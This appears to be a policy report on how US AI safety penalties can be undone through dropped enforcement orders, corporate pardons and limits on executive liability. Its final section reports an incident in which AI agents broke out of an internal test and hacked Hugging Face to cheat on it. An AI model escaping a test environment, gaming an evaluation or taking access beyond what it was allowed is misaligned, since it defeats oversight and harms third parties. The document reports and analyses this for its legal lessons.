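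Toyota was one of several companies that the CFPB released early from enforcement actions. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* reports that Navy Federal, a credit union, escaped $80 million in payments to customers, and that the bureau was clearing old cases before expected staff cuts. Staff cuts would explain why the bureau stopped supervising companies, but not why it excused them from repaying customers. The Consumer Federation of America's *Trump’s CFPB Has Let More Than 40 Lawbreakers Off the Hook* (2025) counts 42 public actions that the bureau dropped or rolled back in eight months, typically without explanation or notice.

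Apple had already paid its $25 million penalty when Vought ended the order against it that September, so his decision released the company only from its continuing duties. If an agency let the invented AI developer pay its $1.25 billion fine in five equal yearly instalments, and a lenient government took office after the second, the new officials could cancel the remaining $750 million. They would find it much harder to return money that the Treasury had already received.

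The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau failed to undo a settlement that a court had approved. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the bureau sued Townstone Financial, a small mortgage lender in Chicago, claiming that comments on its radio show discouraged Black people from applying for loans. Townstone paid $105,000 to settle in 2024. In March 2025, officials in Trump's second administration said that the bureau had persecuted the company without evidence. Both sides asked the court to cancel the settlement, but Judge Franklin Valderrama refused on June 12 (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Trump CFPB's Bid to Vacate Chicago Redlining Deal*, 2025). He warned that granting the request would invite each new administration to nullify settlements it thought unwise (ruling quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2025).

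Townstone's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation regard the charges as bogus (Yeatman, 2025, *Judge won’t allow CFPB to vacate settlement in ‘unjust’ Townstone case*). If they are right, the ruling left an innocent company with a penalty that even the government no longer defended, which is a drawback of making judgments hard to undo. But if courts cancelled penalties whenever the current government disliked them, companies would have a reason to wait for a friendlier government.

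The attorneys general of California and New York have to sue to collect fines from AI developers, so a later attorney general would probably need a judge to cancel a judgment. An official who wanted to help a developer could still be slow to collect the money.

### The Rytr order

The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, is the clearest example so far of a US agency cancelling an order against an AI company. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that subscribers could use Rytr's tool for writing customer reviews to produce fake ones, and that some had generated hundreds or even thousands. Rytr settled, paying no fine but agreeing to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The Commission's Democratic majority approved the final order on December 16, five weeks before Trump's inauguration, over the objections of its two Republicans,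 Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel "any that unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden. On December 22 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, its first cancellation under the plan, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson was chairman by then, and the only other commissioner was also a Republican because Trump had dismissed the Democrats.

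The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the 2024 dissents. The original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew its customers were deceiving people. It acknowledged that the tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit. Ferguson had argued that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils and printers, because people can use their products to write false advertisements.

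These are serious objections, and the case was an easy one for the new Commission to choose. The FTC was also still pursuing fake reviews. The law firm Reed Smith points out that about 30 minutes after announcing the decision, the FTC said it had sent warning letters about reviews to ten companies.

But the FTC can use the same power in strong cases too. It can cancel an order whenever it decides that the public interest requires it, and it has broad discretion in making that decision. It must normally give the company notice and 30 days to respond, but Rytr waived this right, as almost any company would. Since the agency and the company both wanted the order cancelled, no party was left to defend it. In the same way, the FTC could cancel a future order requiring an AI developer to test its models, even if the original violation had been flagrant.

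### Were the dropped cases weak?

The administration's general explanation is that its predecessor had "weaponized" law enforcement. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a review of how agencies including the FTC and the SEC had used their powers under Biden. When Vought dropped a case against the lending company Solo Funds, he said "the weaponization of ‘consumer protection’ must end". Trump gave a different reason for pausing enforcement of the foreign bribery law in February 2025, saying that it put American companies at a disadvantage.

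The argument about weak legal theories is strongest where the law was unclear. Cryptocurrency companies had complained for years that the SEC was suing them under rules written for shares and bonds instead of writing new ones. A government that believes a case is legally unsound has good reason to drop it, since continuing would punish a company that may have done nothing wrong. But when the SEC dropped its case against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, it said it was doing so to help reform its approach to the industry, not because of any view of the merits. A judge had allowed most of that case to proceed the year before. Toyota's case did not depend on a novel legal theory, since it involved withheld refunds and false credit reports.

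Early cases against AI developers will be open to the same argument. No court has interpreted a new safety law, so a lenient government can almost always call the first cases under it novel. That would be easier if the case depended on the meaning of a word like "unjustifiable" or "unfair" than if the developer had failed to publish a document by a fixed date.

### What is new since 2025

New governments have long dropped some of their predecessors' cases. The Justice Department sued IBM for monopolisation in January 1969, in the last days of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. It dropped the case as without merit in 1982, under Ronald Reagan. Under Bill Clinton, the department won an order to break up Microsoft. An appeals court overturned the order in June 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and that September George W. Bush's administration announced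 that it would no longer seek a break-up. Bush's environmental officials also dropped investigations of about 50 power plants in 2003, after relaxing pollution rules. Democratic administrations have also dropped cases. Within two weeks of Joe Biden taking office in 2021, his Justice Department withdrew a lawsuit accusing Yale University of discriminating against white and Asian American applicants.

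Penalties at the Environmental Protection Agency also fell by 84% in the first year of Trump's first term, excluding cases completed under Barack Obama, according to a Public Citizen press release carried by Common Dreams (2018). Many of the investigations behind that year's penalties would have begun under Obama, so a company could benefit from the election without a pardon or a public dismissal.

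The new administration moved faster in 2025. In little more than a month, it halted or tried to dismiss cases against at least 89 companies, a quarter of the prominent ones Public Citizen was tracking, according to Michigan Public (2025). The group launched its tracker only that January, so there is no equivalent count from earlier transitions to show how much larger this total is than usual.

The evidence is better that cancelling finished cases is new. IBM, Microsoft and Yale were still in litigation when the government changed its position, whereas Toyota and Rytr had already accepted their orders. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the FTC appears to have cancelled a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades. The AI Action Plan went further by directing the agency to look for orders to cancel in one favoured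 industry. A developer that settles with a federal agency today therefore has reason to treat the settlement's continuing duties as temporary, particularly if it can delay the expensive ones until after the next election.

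## Pardons of executives and companies

In the Ripple and Townstone cases, judges refused to let officials undo a final judgment. If those companies had been convicted of federal crimes, the president could have pardoned them without a judge's approval. But a pardon does not cover a good deal of what a company can owe the government.

### What a president can forgive

The US Constitution allows the president to pardon "Offences against the United States", except in cases of impeachment. This covers every federal crime. The president can grant a pardon at any time after the crime, even before prosecutors file charges, without waiting for an application. The president can also attach conditions, and if the recipient breaks them, the original sentence returns. Congress cannot restrict the power by statute. *Pardoning Corporations*, a 2025 article by Stras in the *University of Chicago Law Review*,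 argues that even a pardon bought with a bribe would take effect, although the president might face prosecution for taking the money.

A president cannot pardon state crimes. He also cannot pardon civil penalties, because the Supreme Court has treated the pardon power as applying to crimes. At least one scholar thinks the Court got this wrong, but Stras doubts it will reopen the question.

A pardon also does not restore property or money that has already passed to someone else, including the Treasury. During the Civil War, the federal government seized property from supporters of the Confederacy, sold it and kept the proceeds. On Christmas Day 1868, President Andrew Johnson pardoned everyone who had taken part in the rebellion. John Knote, whose property had been seized and sold, sued for its value. In *Knote v. United States* (1877), the Supreme Court ruled that his pardon did not entitle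 him to the money, because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury.

### Why it pays to pay late

Under this rule, a pardon can cancel a fine that a company still owes but can rarely recover one it has paid. The money may still be recoverable while a court or an official is holding it, but officials must usually deposit it within three days. Stras reports that pardoned people who have sued for refunds after the deposit have lost.

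HDR Global Trading, which owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, benefited from the rule. It pleaded guilty in 2024 to breaking a law that requires financial companies to guard against money laundering. On January 27, 2025, the court entered a judgment giving it 60 days to pay a $100 million fine. President Trump pardoned it on March 27, hours before the deadline according to The Intercept's *Trump Just Pardoned … a Corporation?*, and the company said it had not paid. If it had paid in January, it almost certainly could not have recovered the money.

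Courts ordered Jason Galanis to pay victims about $85 million in restitution for several securities frauds. Trump commuted his sentence on March 28, 2025, and released him from any further payments. Days later, Galanis asked a federal court to return $2 million he had already paid, and the court quickly refused, according to a report by House Judiciary Democrats. Trump's grants have treated restitution as forgivable until it is paid, though victims may think of it as theirs from the day a judge orders it.

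Suppose a court orders the hypothetical developer to pay a criminal fine of $1.25 billion, and the developer sees a 50% chance of a pardon within three years. If the money is due this week, the developer loses $1.25 billion. If it can delay payment for three years, it expects to lose only $625 million, even ignoring the interest it earns. Stras acknowledges that the rule gives companies a reason to pay late if they are willing to risk punishment for contempt of court. Judges could reduce the problem by setting shorter deadlines, and a law requiring developers to hand over money before any violation would remove most of it.

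A company that has already paid its fine may still want a pardon, because a pardon can lift restrictions that follow a conviction, such as exclusion from government contracts.

### Can a president pardon a company?

Until 2025, presidents had almost no experience pardoning companies. In 1977, Jimmy Carter's White House considered a request from Emprise, a sports business convicted over a scheme in which mobsters used its money to buy into a Las Vegas casino. The FBI's director thought the pardon power did not cover corporations, but the Justice Department disagreed. The White House decided Emprise was eligible but did not deserve a pardon.

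Stras finds the wording of the Constitution inconclusive on whether a company can be pardoned. In 1833 the Supreme Court described a pardon as sparing "the individual on whom it is bestowed", which suggests a human being. Other definitions from the period refer only to forgiving an offence and do not specify who committed it. He relies instead on history, because the Supreme Court interprets the pardon clause in light of English practice.

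English pardons had covered corporations since at least 1461, and a general pardon in 1660 expressly included them. In the 1680s, Charles II took the City of London to court for illegally taxing a market and circulating seditious petitions. The City argued that a corporation could not be punished for a crime, and asked whether the king proposed to hang it by the neck. The judges answered that corporations must be able to commit crimes, since some had already been pardoned. Charles then offered London a pardon if it let him veto some of its elected officials. London refused and lost its charter. The Massachusetts Bay Company, which governed the colony, had also relied on the 1660 pardon, and Stras argues that Americans still remembered this when they wrote the Constitution.

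The London case is a weak precedent because the king had packed the court and Parliament later reversed the judgment. Several of the other examples are acts of Parliament, not decisions by a king alone. But the examples show that lawyers of the time assumed a corporation could be pardoned, which is what Stras needs to establish.

The law professor Kimberly Wehle took the opposite view in The Hill, arguing that the traditional reasons for pardons do not apply to companies. Kings spared people who were too poor to pay a fine or who faced execution for a minor crime, and presidents have used amnesties to heal the country after a crisis. A company cannot be jailed or hanged. This is a better argument against granting such pardons than against the power to grant them, and it has exceptions. For example, a pardon for Arthur Andersen could have been an act of mercy towards its employees.

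Most experts who spoke to The Intercept thought Trump had acted within his powers. The courts may never decide the question, because a pardoned company and the Justice Department would normally both defend the pardon.

Some governors can probably pardon companies too. Frank Murkowski of Alaska did so in 2006, with four days left in his term. Whitewater Engineering had been convicted of criminally negligent homicide after a worker died in an avalanche, and the pardon released it from around $250,000 it still owed the state. Stras sees a plausible argument against corporate pardons in seven states, but California, New York and Illinois are not among them. The power to pardon companies doesn't affect those three states' AI laws while the penalties are civil. If one of them made reckless development a crime, its legislature might want to exclude companies from clemency in the same bill. Stras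 believes most state constitutions allow legislatures to do this.

### Clemency since January 2025

By July 2026, Trump had pardoned eight companies and commuted the sentence of a ninth, according to the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. The table shows the main business cases.

| Recipient | Offence | Clemency | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
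| HDR Global Trading (BitMEX) | Weak controls on money laundering | Pardon, March 27, 2025 | $100 million fine |
| Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola | Defrauding investors | Pardon, March 27, 2025 | $695.2 million in restitution, requested but not yet ordered |
| Ozy Media and its founder, Carlos Watson | Defrauding investors | Commutations, March 28, 2025 | $36.8 million in restitution and $59.6 million in forfeited gains |
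| Jason Galanis | Securities fraud | Commutation, March 28, 2025 | About $85 million in restitution |
| Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Weak controls on money laundering | Pardon, October 21, 2025 | $50 million fine |
| Timothy Leiweke of Oak View Group, an arena company | Bid-rigging (charged but not tried) | Pardon, December 2, 2025 | Possible fine of $1 million |
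| Six diesel and trucking companies and nine people | Tampering with pollution controls | Pardons, July 3, 2026 | About $2.9 million in fines on the companies, some shared with their owners |

Milton's pardon came even earlier in the process than BitMEX's. A jury had convicted him in 2022 of lying to investors about Nikola, which had released a video of a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Trump pardoned him two weeks after prosecutors calculated what he should repay and before the judge had ruled on it. House Judiciary Democrats point out that Milton and his wife gave more than $1.8 million to committees supporting Trump's campaign in the weeks before the 2024 election. Whether or not the donations led to the pardon, the sequence may encourage other defendants to donate.

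In Ozy's case, the administration used both clemency and lenient enforcement. One of the company's executives had impersonated a YouTube executive on a call with Goldman Sachs, which was considering a $40 million investment. Trump commuted Watson's sentence hours before he was due to report to prison, and cancelled the money he and the company owed. Months later, the government also closed its civil fraud case against Ozy, which a pardon could not have ended.

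Zhao had already served his four-month prison sentence when Trump pardoned him. Binance had agreed in 2023 to pay more than $4 billion, and the pardon did not cover the company. House Judiciary Democrats say Binance engineers built much of the technology for World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business co-founded by Trump's family. Zhao says people have misconstrued the relationship, and Trump told CBS News that he had "no idea" who Zhao was.

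Leiweke's pardon is harder to explain by a change of government. Trump's own Justice Department charged him in July 2025 with rigging the bidding for an arena in Austin, Texas, and Trump pardoned him less than five months later. In May 2025 the private equity executive David Gentile received a seven-year sentence for fraud, which Trump's chosen prosecutor in Brooklyn called a warning to other fraudsters. Trump commuted the sentence that November, less than two weeks after Gentile entered prison. A developer facing a strict prosecutor may therefore receive clemency from the president who appointed that prosecutor, without waiting for an election.

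Of the pardoned crimes, the diesel mechanics' are the most like breaking an AI safety rule. The mechanics removed or disabled equipment that the law required, which harmed the public, and their customers were glad to pay for it. Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, reports that one mechanic, Aaron Rudolf, helped sell or install more than 250,000 devices that defeat pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the extra pollution was equivalent to adding 11 million vehicles to the road. Trump described the mechanics' crimes as "fixing their car". Many of those convicted say they were helping people who could not afford to repair their emissions systems, and some say they didn't know it was illegal, though the EPA had warned at least some of them.

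These cases also show the limits of a pardon. Rudolf and his company faced a $7 million civil penalty on top of $3 million in criminal fines. The pardon could forgive any unpaid part of his criminal fine, but not the civil penalty.

Trump had pardoned another diesel mechanic, Troy Lake, in November 2025, and Guillén reports that this increased interest from people with similar convictions. On December 3, 2026, Trump granted clemency to 63 more people. The nine names that the White House highlighted for Clean Air Act violations were all individuals, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026), though the White House did not immediately publish the full list. Anyone tempted to disable a truck's pollution controls now has good reason to expect clemency, and may not be prosecuted at all, because the administration has also reversed its policy on prosecuting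 this crime.

A pardon is still unlikely for companies in general. Federal juries convict around 100 companies a year, according to Reason (2025), so nine grants in 18 months is about 6% of the convictions in that time. The true chance is lower, since some of the pardoned companies were convicted before 2025. If the hypothetical developer faced a 6% chance of a pardon, the fine needed to deter it would rise only from $1.25 billion to about $1.33 billion. But seven of the eight pardoned companies were in the diesel or trucking business, so a company's chances depend heavily on whether the president sympathises with its industry.

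### How much money has been forgiven

Published totals range from about $200 million to $1.65 billion, mainly because they count different things.

In an NBC News analysis, *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes that came with hundreds of millions*, Auston-Babcock and Shannon (2026) found that the 87 people and one company pardoned in the first year of Trump's second term had been ordered to pay more than $298 million in fines and restitution. The figure excludes commutations, such as those of Ozy and Galanis, and the forfeiture of criminal gains. It is unclear how much of the court-ordered amount the recipients had already paid. By the same method, the totals were $276 million for Trump's entire first term, $2.5 million for Barack Obama's two terms and just under $700,000 for Joe Biden's one.

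Bloomberg counted only companies but included commutations. Its July 2026 report, quoted in beSpacific's *Trump’s Super Pardon*, found that clemency for companies had wiped out almost $200 million. BitMEX and Ozy account for about $196 million of that.

The highest figure comes from the House Judiciary Democrats' report of August 2026, which adds up $1.1 billion in restitution, $351 million in forfeitures and $205 million in fines. Their staff wrote the report to attack Trump, whose White House it calls the most corrupt in American history. But it lists every sum, mostly from Justice Department records, so readers can check the arithmetic. The report notes that its total includes the $695.2 million that prosecutors wanted from Milton and almost $40 million that the British investor Joseph Lewis had already paid. Without those two items, the total falls to about $918 million, and other recipients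 may also have paid part of what they owed.

By any of these counts, Trump has forgiven far more than his recent predecessors. Former pardon attorney Liz Oyer told ABC News that the Justice Department does not usually recommend a pardon for someone who owes a lot of restitution, according to Good Morning America. *Clemency Favors White Collar Offenders, New Study Shows* (Bantz, 2026) reports that Todd Haugh of Indiana University examined decades of clemency decisions and found that white-collar defendants were more likely than others to receive pardons, especially under Trump. Business executives were therefore more likely to be pardoned than other offenders even before 2025.

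### Were the recipients treated unfairly?

The White House says that lawyers review every request and that Trump wants to help people who were "overprosecuted by a weaponized DOJ" under Biden. Correcting unjust prosecutions is one of the main purposes of clemency, and some of the people Trump has pardoned may have had a good case for a pardon.

But the explanation does not fit several of the business cases. Galanis was sentenced in 2017, during Trump's first term. The EPA also began its campaign against diesel tampering in that term, and Trump's second administration brought the charge against Leiweke. The Justice Department's guidelines, which don't bind the president, call for a five-year wait after conviction or release and treat remorse and restitution as important. The Marshall Project (2025) found that many of Trump's early pardons departed from these guidelines.

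Other presidents have granted pardons that were difficult to defend. On his last day in office in 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a fugitive commodities trader who was then on the FBI's Ten Most Wanted list, according to the Cato Institute. Biden pardoned his son Hunter in December 2024 after repeatedly saying he would not. On his last day in office, he pardoned several other relatives, along with officials and members of Congress who he feared would face prosecution under Trump, although none had been charged.

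Presidents have often left their most controversial pardons until the end of a term, when voters can no longer punish them. Murkowski did the same in Alaska. Public anger is therefore a weak safeguard even under a president who cares about it, because a company whose case lasts several years can expect at least one presidential term to end before it has to pay. The Cato Institute also says that people were outraged by the Rich pardon but are now resigned to similar ones. If that is right, presidents have less reason to wait for the end of a term.

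Intermediaries close to Trump sell access to him for up to $2 million per engagement, according to a Reuters investigation cited by House Judiciary Democrats. For a company facing a $1.25 billion criminal fine, a $2 million fee would be worth paying if it raised the chance of a full pardon by more than 0.16 percentage points. NBC News reported that the White House temporarily paused pardons to tighten its review after senior officials worried that clemency had become a lucrative business for lobbyists.

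### What reoffending can tell us

Eliyahu Weinstein is one of two recipients of clemency in Trump's first term who have since been convicted again. He was serving 24 years for frauds that cost investors about $230 million when Trump commuted his sentence in January 2021. Soon after his release, he began a new scheme under a false name and took $44 million from people who thought they were financing medical supplies and baby formula for Ukraine. He received a 37-year sentence in 2025.

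In January 2021, Trump also commuted the sentence of Adriana Camberos, who had helped sell counterfeit energy drinks. In October 2024, a jury convicted her and her brother of another fraud, in which they bought groceries at a discount by promising to sell them in Mexico and then sold them in the United States. The court ordered them to pay almost $49 million in restitution. Trump pardoned them both in January 2026.

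Two cases cannot establish that clemency taught the offenders they could get away with fraud. Journalists seldom write about pardoned fraudsters who don't reoffend, and many fraudsters who serve their full sentences do. Even a complete count would need to be compared with the rate among similar people who received no pardon. The same comparison would be needed to interpret a figure from House Judiciary Democrats, who report that at least 97 of the nearly 1,600 people pardoned over the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 (about 6%) have since been arrested for or convicted of new crimes.

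Reoffending is also the wrong measure here, because it covers only offenders who have already been pardoned. An AI developer that has never broken a safety law might break one because it expects a pardon. Researchers could check whether diesel tampering, which violates the Clean Air Act, rose after the first pardons. But the government became less willing to prosecute it at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any increase.

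### Pardons for AI executives

The Justice Department's list, which runs to July 2026, includes no frontier developer or executive of one. Trump came closest to offering such a pardon in November 2026, when the *New York Post* asked him about pardoning Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Raw Story's *Trump floats possible pardon for Nvidia boss* (2026) reports that he replied, "It's always an option, I guess", and said he did not think it would be necessary. Huang was due to testify before Congress, and Scripps News' *Trump on potential Jensen Huang pardon* (2026) reports that Trump urged him to tell the truth. Business Standard's *Pardon for reinstated Nvidia chief Huang was 'always an option', says Trump* (2026) says Nvidia's board had just reinstated Huang after Trump intervened on his behalf.

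In a television interview the same month, Trump said he expected to issue "tremendous numbers" of pardons before leaving office, possibly including some for people who "got within a thousand miles of the Oval Office".

Remarks like these weaken deterrence only if executives believe them. A president cannot pardon a crime before it is committed, so an executive who breaks the law hoping for a pardon has no legal protection if the president changes his mind. Anthropic's dispute with the administration shows how quickly a company can lose favour. Executives may therefore doubt a promised pardon as much as they would a threatened penalty. A cautious executive would be unwise to risk prison because of a remark to a newspaper, but might feel safer after seeing several people in the same position go free.

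### What Congress could do

Congress cannot take away the pardon power, but Stras suggests two ways to limit its effect on companies. The simpler is to refuse to fund refunds of pardoned fines. No statute currently guarantees such refunds, but a president might find money in a broadly worded budget. In Stras's example, a president pardons a military contractor and refunds its fine from war funds, arguing that the refund will help the company rejoin the war effort. A president could make a similar argument for an AI developer that supplies the armed forces, so Congress would do better to prohibit refunds expressly. A prohibition would protect only fines that companies had already paid.

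The other remedy is to replace corporate crimes with civil offences, which a president cannot pardon. Congress would have to repeal the criminal penalties, not just add civil ones, because otherwise an administration that wanted to keep the option of a pardon could bring a criminal case instead. Stras accepts that this would give up the public condemnation that comes with a conviction.

But he goes too far when he calls civil punishments the only ones that can survive a later president's whims. Toyota's case showed that a civil penalty is protected from a pardon, but officials can still decline to collect it.

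The choice between civil and criminal penalties for AI developers matters most for individuals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a president could use the pardon power to cancel the prison sentence of an executive who directed a company to defy an emergency order, but not the civil penalties the company owed for doing so.

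## Liability of individual executives

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, not on the executive who approved the violation. A government can penalise the executive instead, by seeking a prison sentence, a personal fine, the return of past pay or a ban from the industry. These penalties differ in what officials have to prove and in how easily later officials could undo them.

### Forms of personal liability

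An executive who lies to investors or tells an engineer to destroy evidence can be personally guilty of a crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that most criminal statutes require prosecutors to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their conduct criminal. If a defendant deliberately avoided learning those facts, prosecutors can sometimes rely on that "willful blindness" instead.

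Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled drugs, although he had played no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the same rule to John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's warehouses, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation (Slabe 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

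The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and pollution, and no AI law includes it. The maximum sentence under US food and drug law is normally a year in prison, and judges seldom impose prison. John Park, the supermarket executive whose conviction the Supreme Court upheld in 1975, was fined $250. However, two egg company executives were each sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

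The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual financial report. If they knowingly certify a false one, they face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. Prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew the report was false, but an executive who has signed it cannot easily claim that someone else was responsible for the accounts. Mark Zuckerberg must make certifications modelled on these under Facebook's 2019 privacy order, and a false one could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

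Regulators can also fine executives in civil cases, which require less proof than criminal ones, or recover their pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, Sarbanes-Oxley allows the SEC to recover a year of bonuses and profits from selling company shares from the chief executive and chief financial officer, even if neither did anything wrong. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect figures. An AI executive who lied about a safety test could keep a bonus under both rules unless the lie distorted the accounts.

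Finally, an agency or court can ban someone from an industry. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine because the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank's board had already taken back about $69 million of his pay.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The most developed system of personal accountability is in British finance. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, makes it harder to use either excuse. It works as follows:

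1. The firm puts a named person in each of its most senior roles, and a regulator must approve that person first.
2. The firm gives the regulator a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Larger firms also have to supply a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that nothing important is left out.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator checks who was responsible for that part of the business.
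4. The regulator must then show that this manager failed to take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent the breach.
5. If it succeeds, it can fine the manager, ban them from the industry or both. The manager can challenge the decision before an independent tribunal.

The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government reversed the burden of proof before that part took effect. Parliament also made it a crime for senior managers to cause a bank to fail through reckless decisions, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but no prosecutor appears to have used this offence.

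The case most relevant to AI is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. They did not accuse him of dishonesty. An AI executive who approved a release without checking that the safety tests were complete would be in much the same position.

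Jes Staley was fined about £642,000 in 2018, when he was chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him over a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Public penalties against senior managers have otherwise been rare.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the regulator was asking firms it supervises about its own scheme, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The small number of penalties could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators rarely pursue cases against them.

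The British government has since decided that the regime is too burdensome. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes intended to halve its cost to firms, partly by requiring fewer approvals. That October, regulators cut the maximum time banks must hold back senior managers' bonuses from eight years to four. Neither change removed the duty to take reasonable steps. But these reforms show that a government trying to attract business can soften a whole system of personal liability without forgiving any particular person.

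### Do executives fear prison more than companies fear fines?

In 1993, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave a theoretical reason for punishing employees as well as companies. A company that expects a large fine will discipline careless employees, but the worst it can do is dismiss them and perhaps sue them for what they own. If the harm is much larger than these losses, the company cannot give employees enough reason to be careful, but a state can because it can imprison them. Personal penalties can also reach executives who have changed jobs and would lose nothing from a fine on their old employer.

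Executives seem to fear personal penalties more than fines on their companies. In 2007 the UK's Office of Fair Trading published a survey of companies and competition lawyers about what deterred price-fixing and similar violations. Both groups ranked criminal penalties first, and the companies ranked disqualifying directors above fines. Scott Hammond, a senior US antitrust prosecutor, said that executives often offered to pay a larger fine in exchange for less time in prison, but never the reverse.

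Hammond had an interest in defending prison sentences, and people answering a survey have nothing at stake. When the Office of Fair Trading published its results, no British court had convicted anyone of the criminal cartel offence, which had existed since 2003. Companies may therefore have ranked first a penalty they did not really expect to face. In 1996, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson took a more indirect approach. They gave business students and executives scenarios about price-fixing, bribery, false sales figures and illegal pollution, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Threats of punishment mattered mostly to people who did not already think the act was wrong.

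Executives probably fear prison and bans, but there is little evidence on how much this fear changes their behavior. Nagin found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. That is another reason not to rely on long sentences that courts rarely impose, especially as prosecutors who settle with a company often charge no individuals.

### Scapegoats, insurance and safety staff

Critics worry that whoever is easiest to blame will be punished. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company or its engineers but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, according to Just Security. The driver may have deserved blame, but she had not designed the system or decided to have only one person watching it. The Senior Managers Regime reduces this problem by settling who is responsible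 before anything goes wrong. A company might still try to assign responsibility to someone with little power, which is one reason for regulators to approve appointments.

A company can also weaken a personal fine by paying it. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allows a company to cover an executive's fines and legal costs if the executive acted in good faith, and insurance often pays for the defence. British financial firms are not allowed to pay their managers' regulatory fines or insure against them. Nobody can serve a prison sentence or a ban on an executive's behalf, although a company could offer higher pay to people who accept the risk.

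The risk might also drive away the people a developer most needs. Two cases have worried security officers. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of concealing a data breach from the FTC, and he received three years' probation. In 2023 the SEC sued Timothy Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, accusing him of misleading investors about the company's defences before a major Russian hack. A judge threw out most of that case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, after a change of government.

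Sullivan was convicted of hiding an incident, and honest safety staff have little to fear from a rule against that. Brown's case is more troubling because he spent two years defending himself against claims that mostly failed. A legislature could protect safety staff by making executives liable only if they had the power to stop a release. A head of safety who was overruled by the chief executive could then plead powerlessness, a defence the Supreme Court recognised in Park. Heads of safety would therefore have good reason to put their objections in writing.

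### Proving what an executive knew

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Slabe cites an independent investigation that found around 700 agents took part in the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

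The agents were not employees, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to hack anything. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that only the first company this happened to could claim it had not known its models might do it.

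Older cases show why repeated warnings matter. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew the design was dangerous. By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. Just Security recounts that the dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, about 30 times before, and that Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them. An AI executive who had read 30 reports of a model escaping its tests would be in a position closer to Knoller's than to Ford's.

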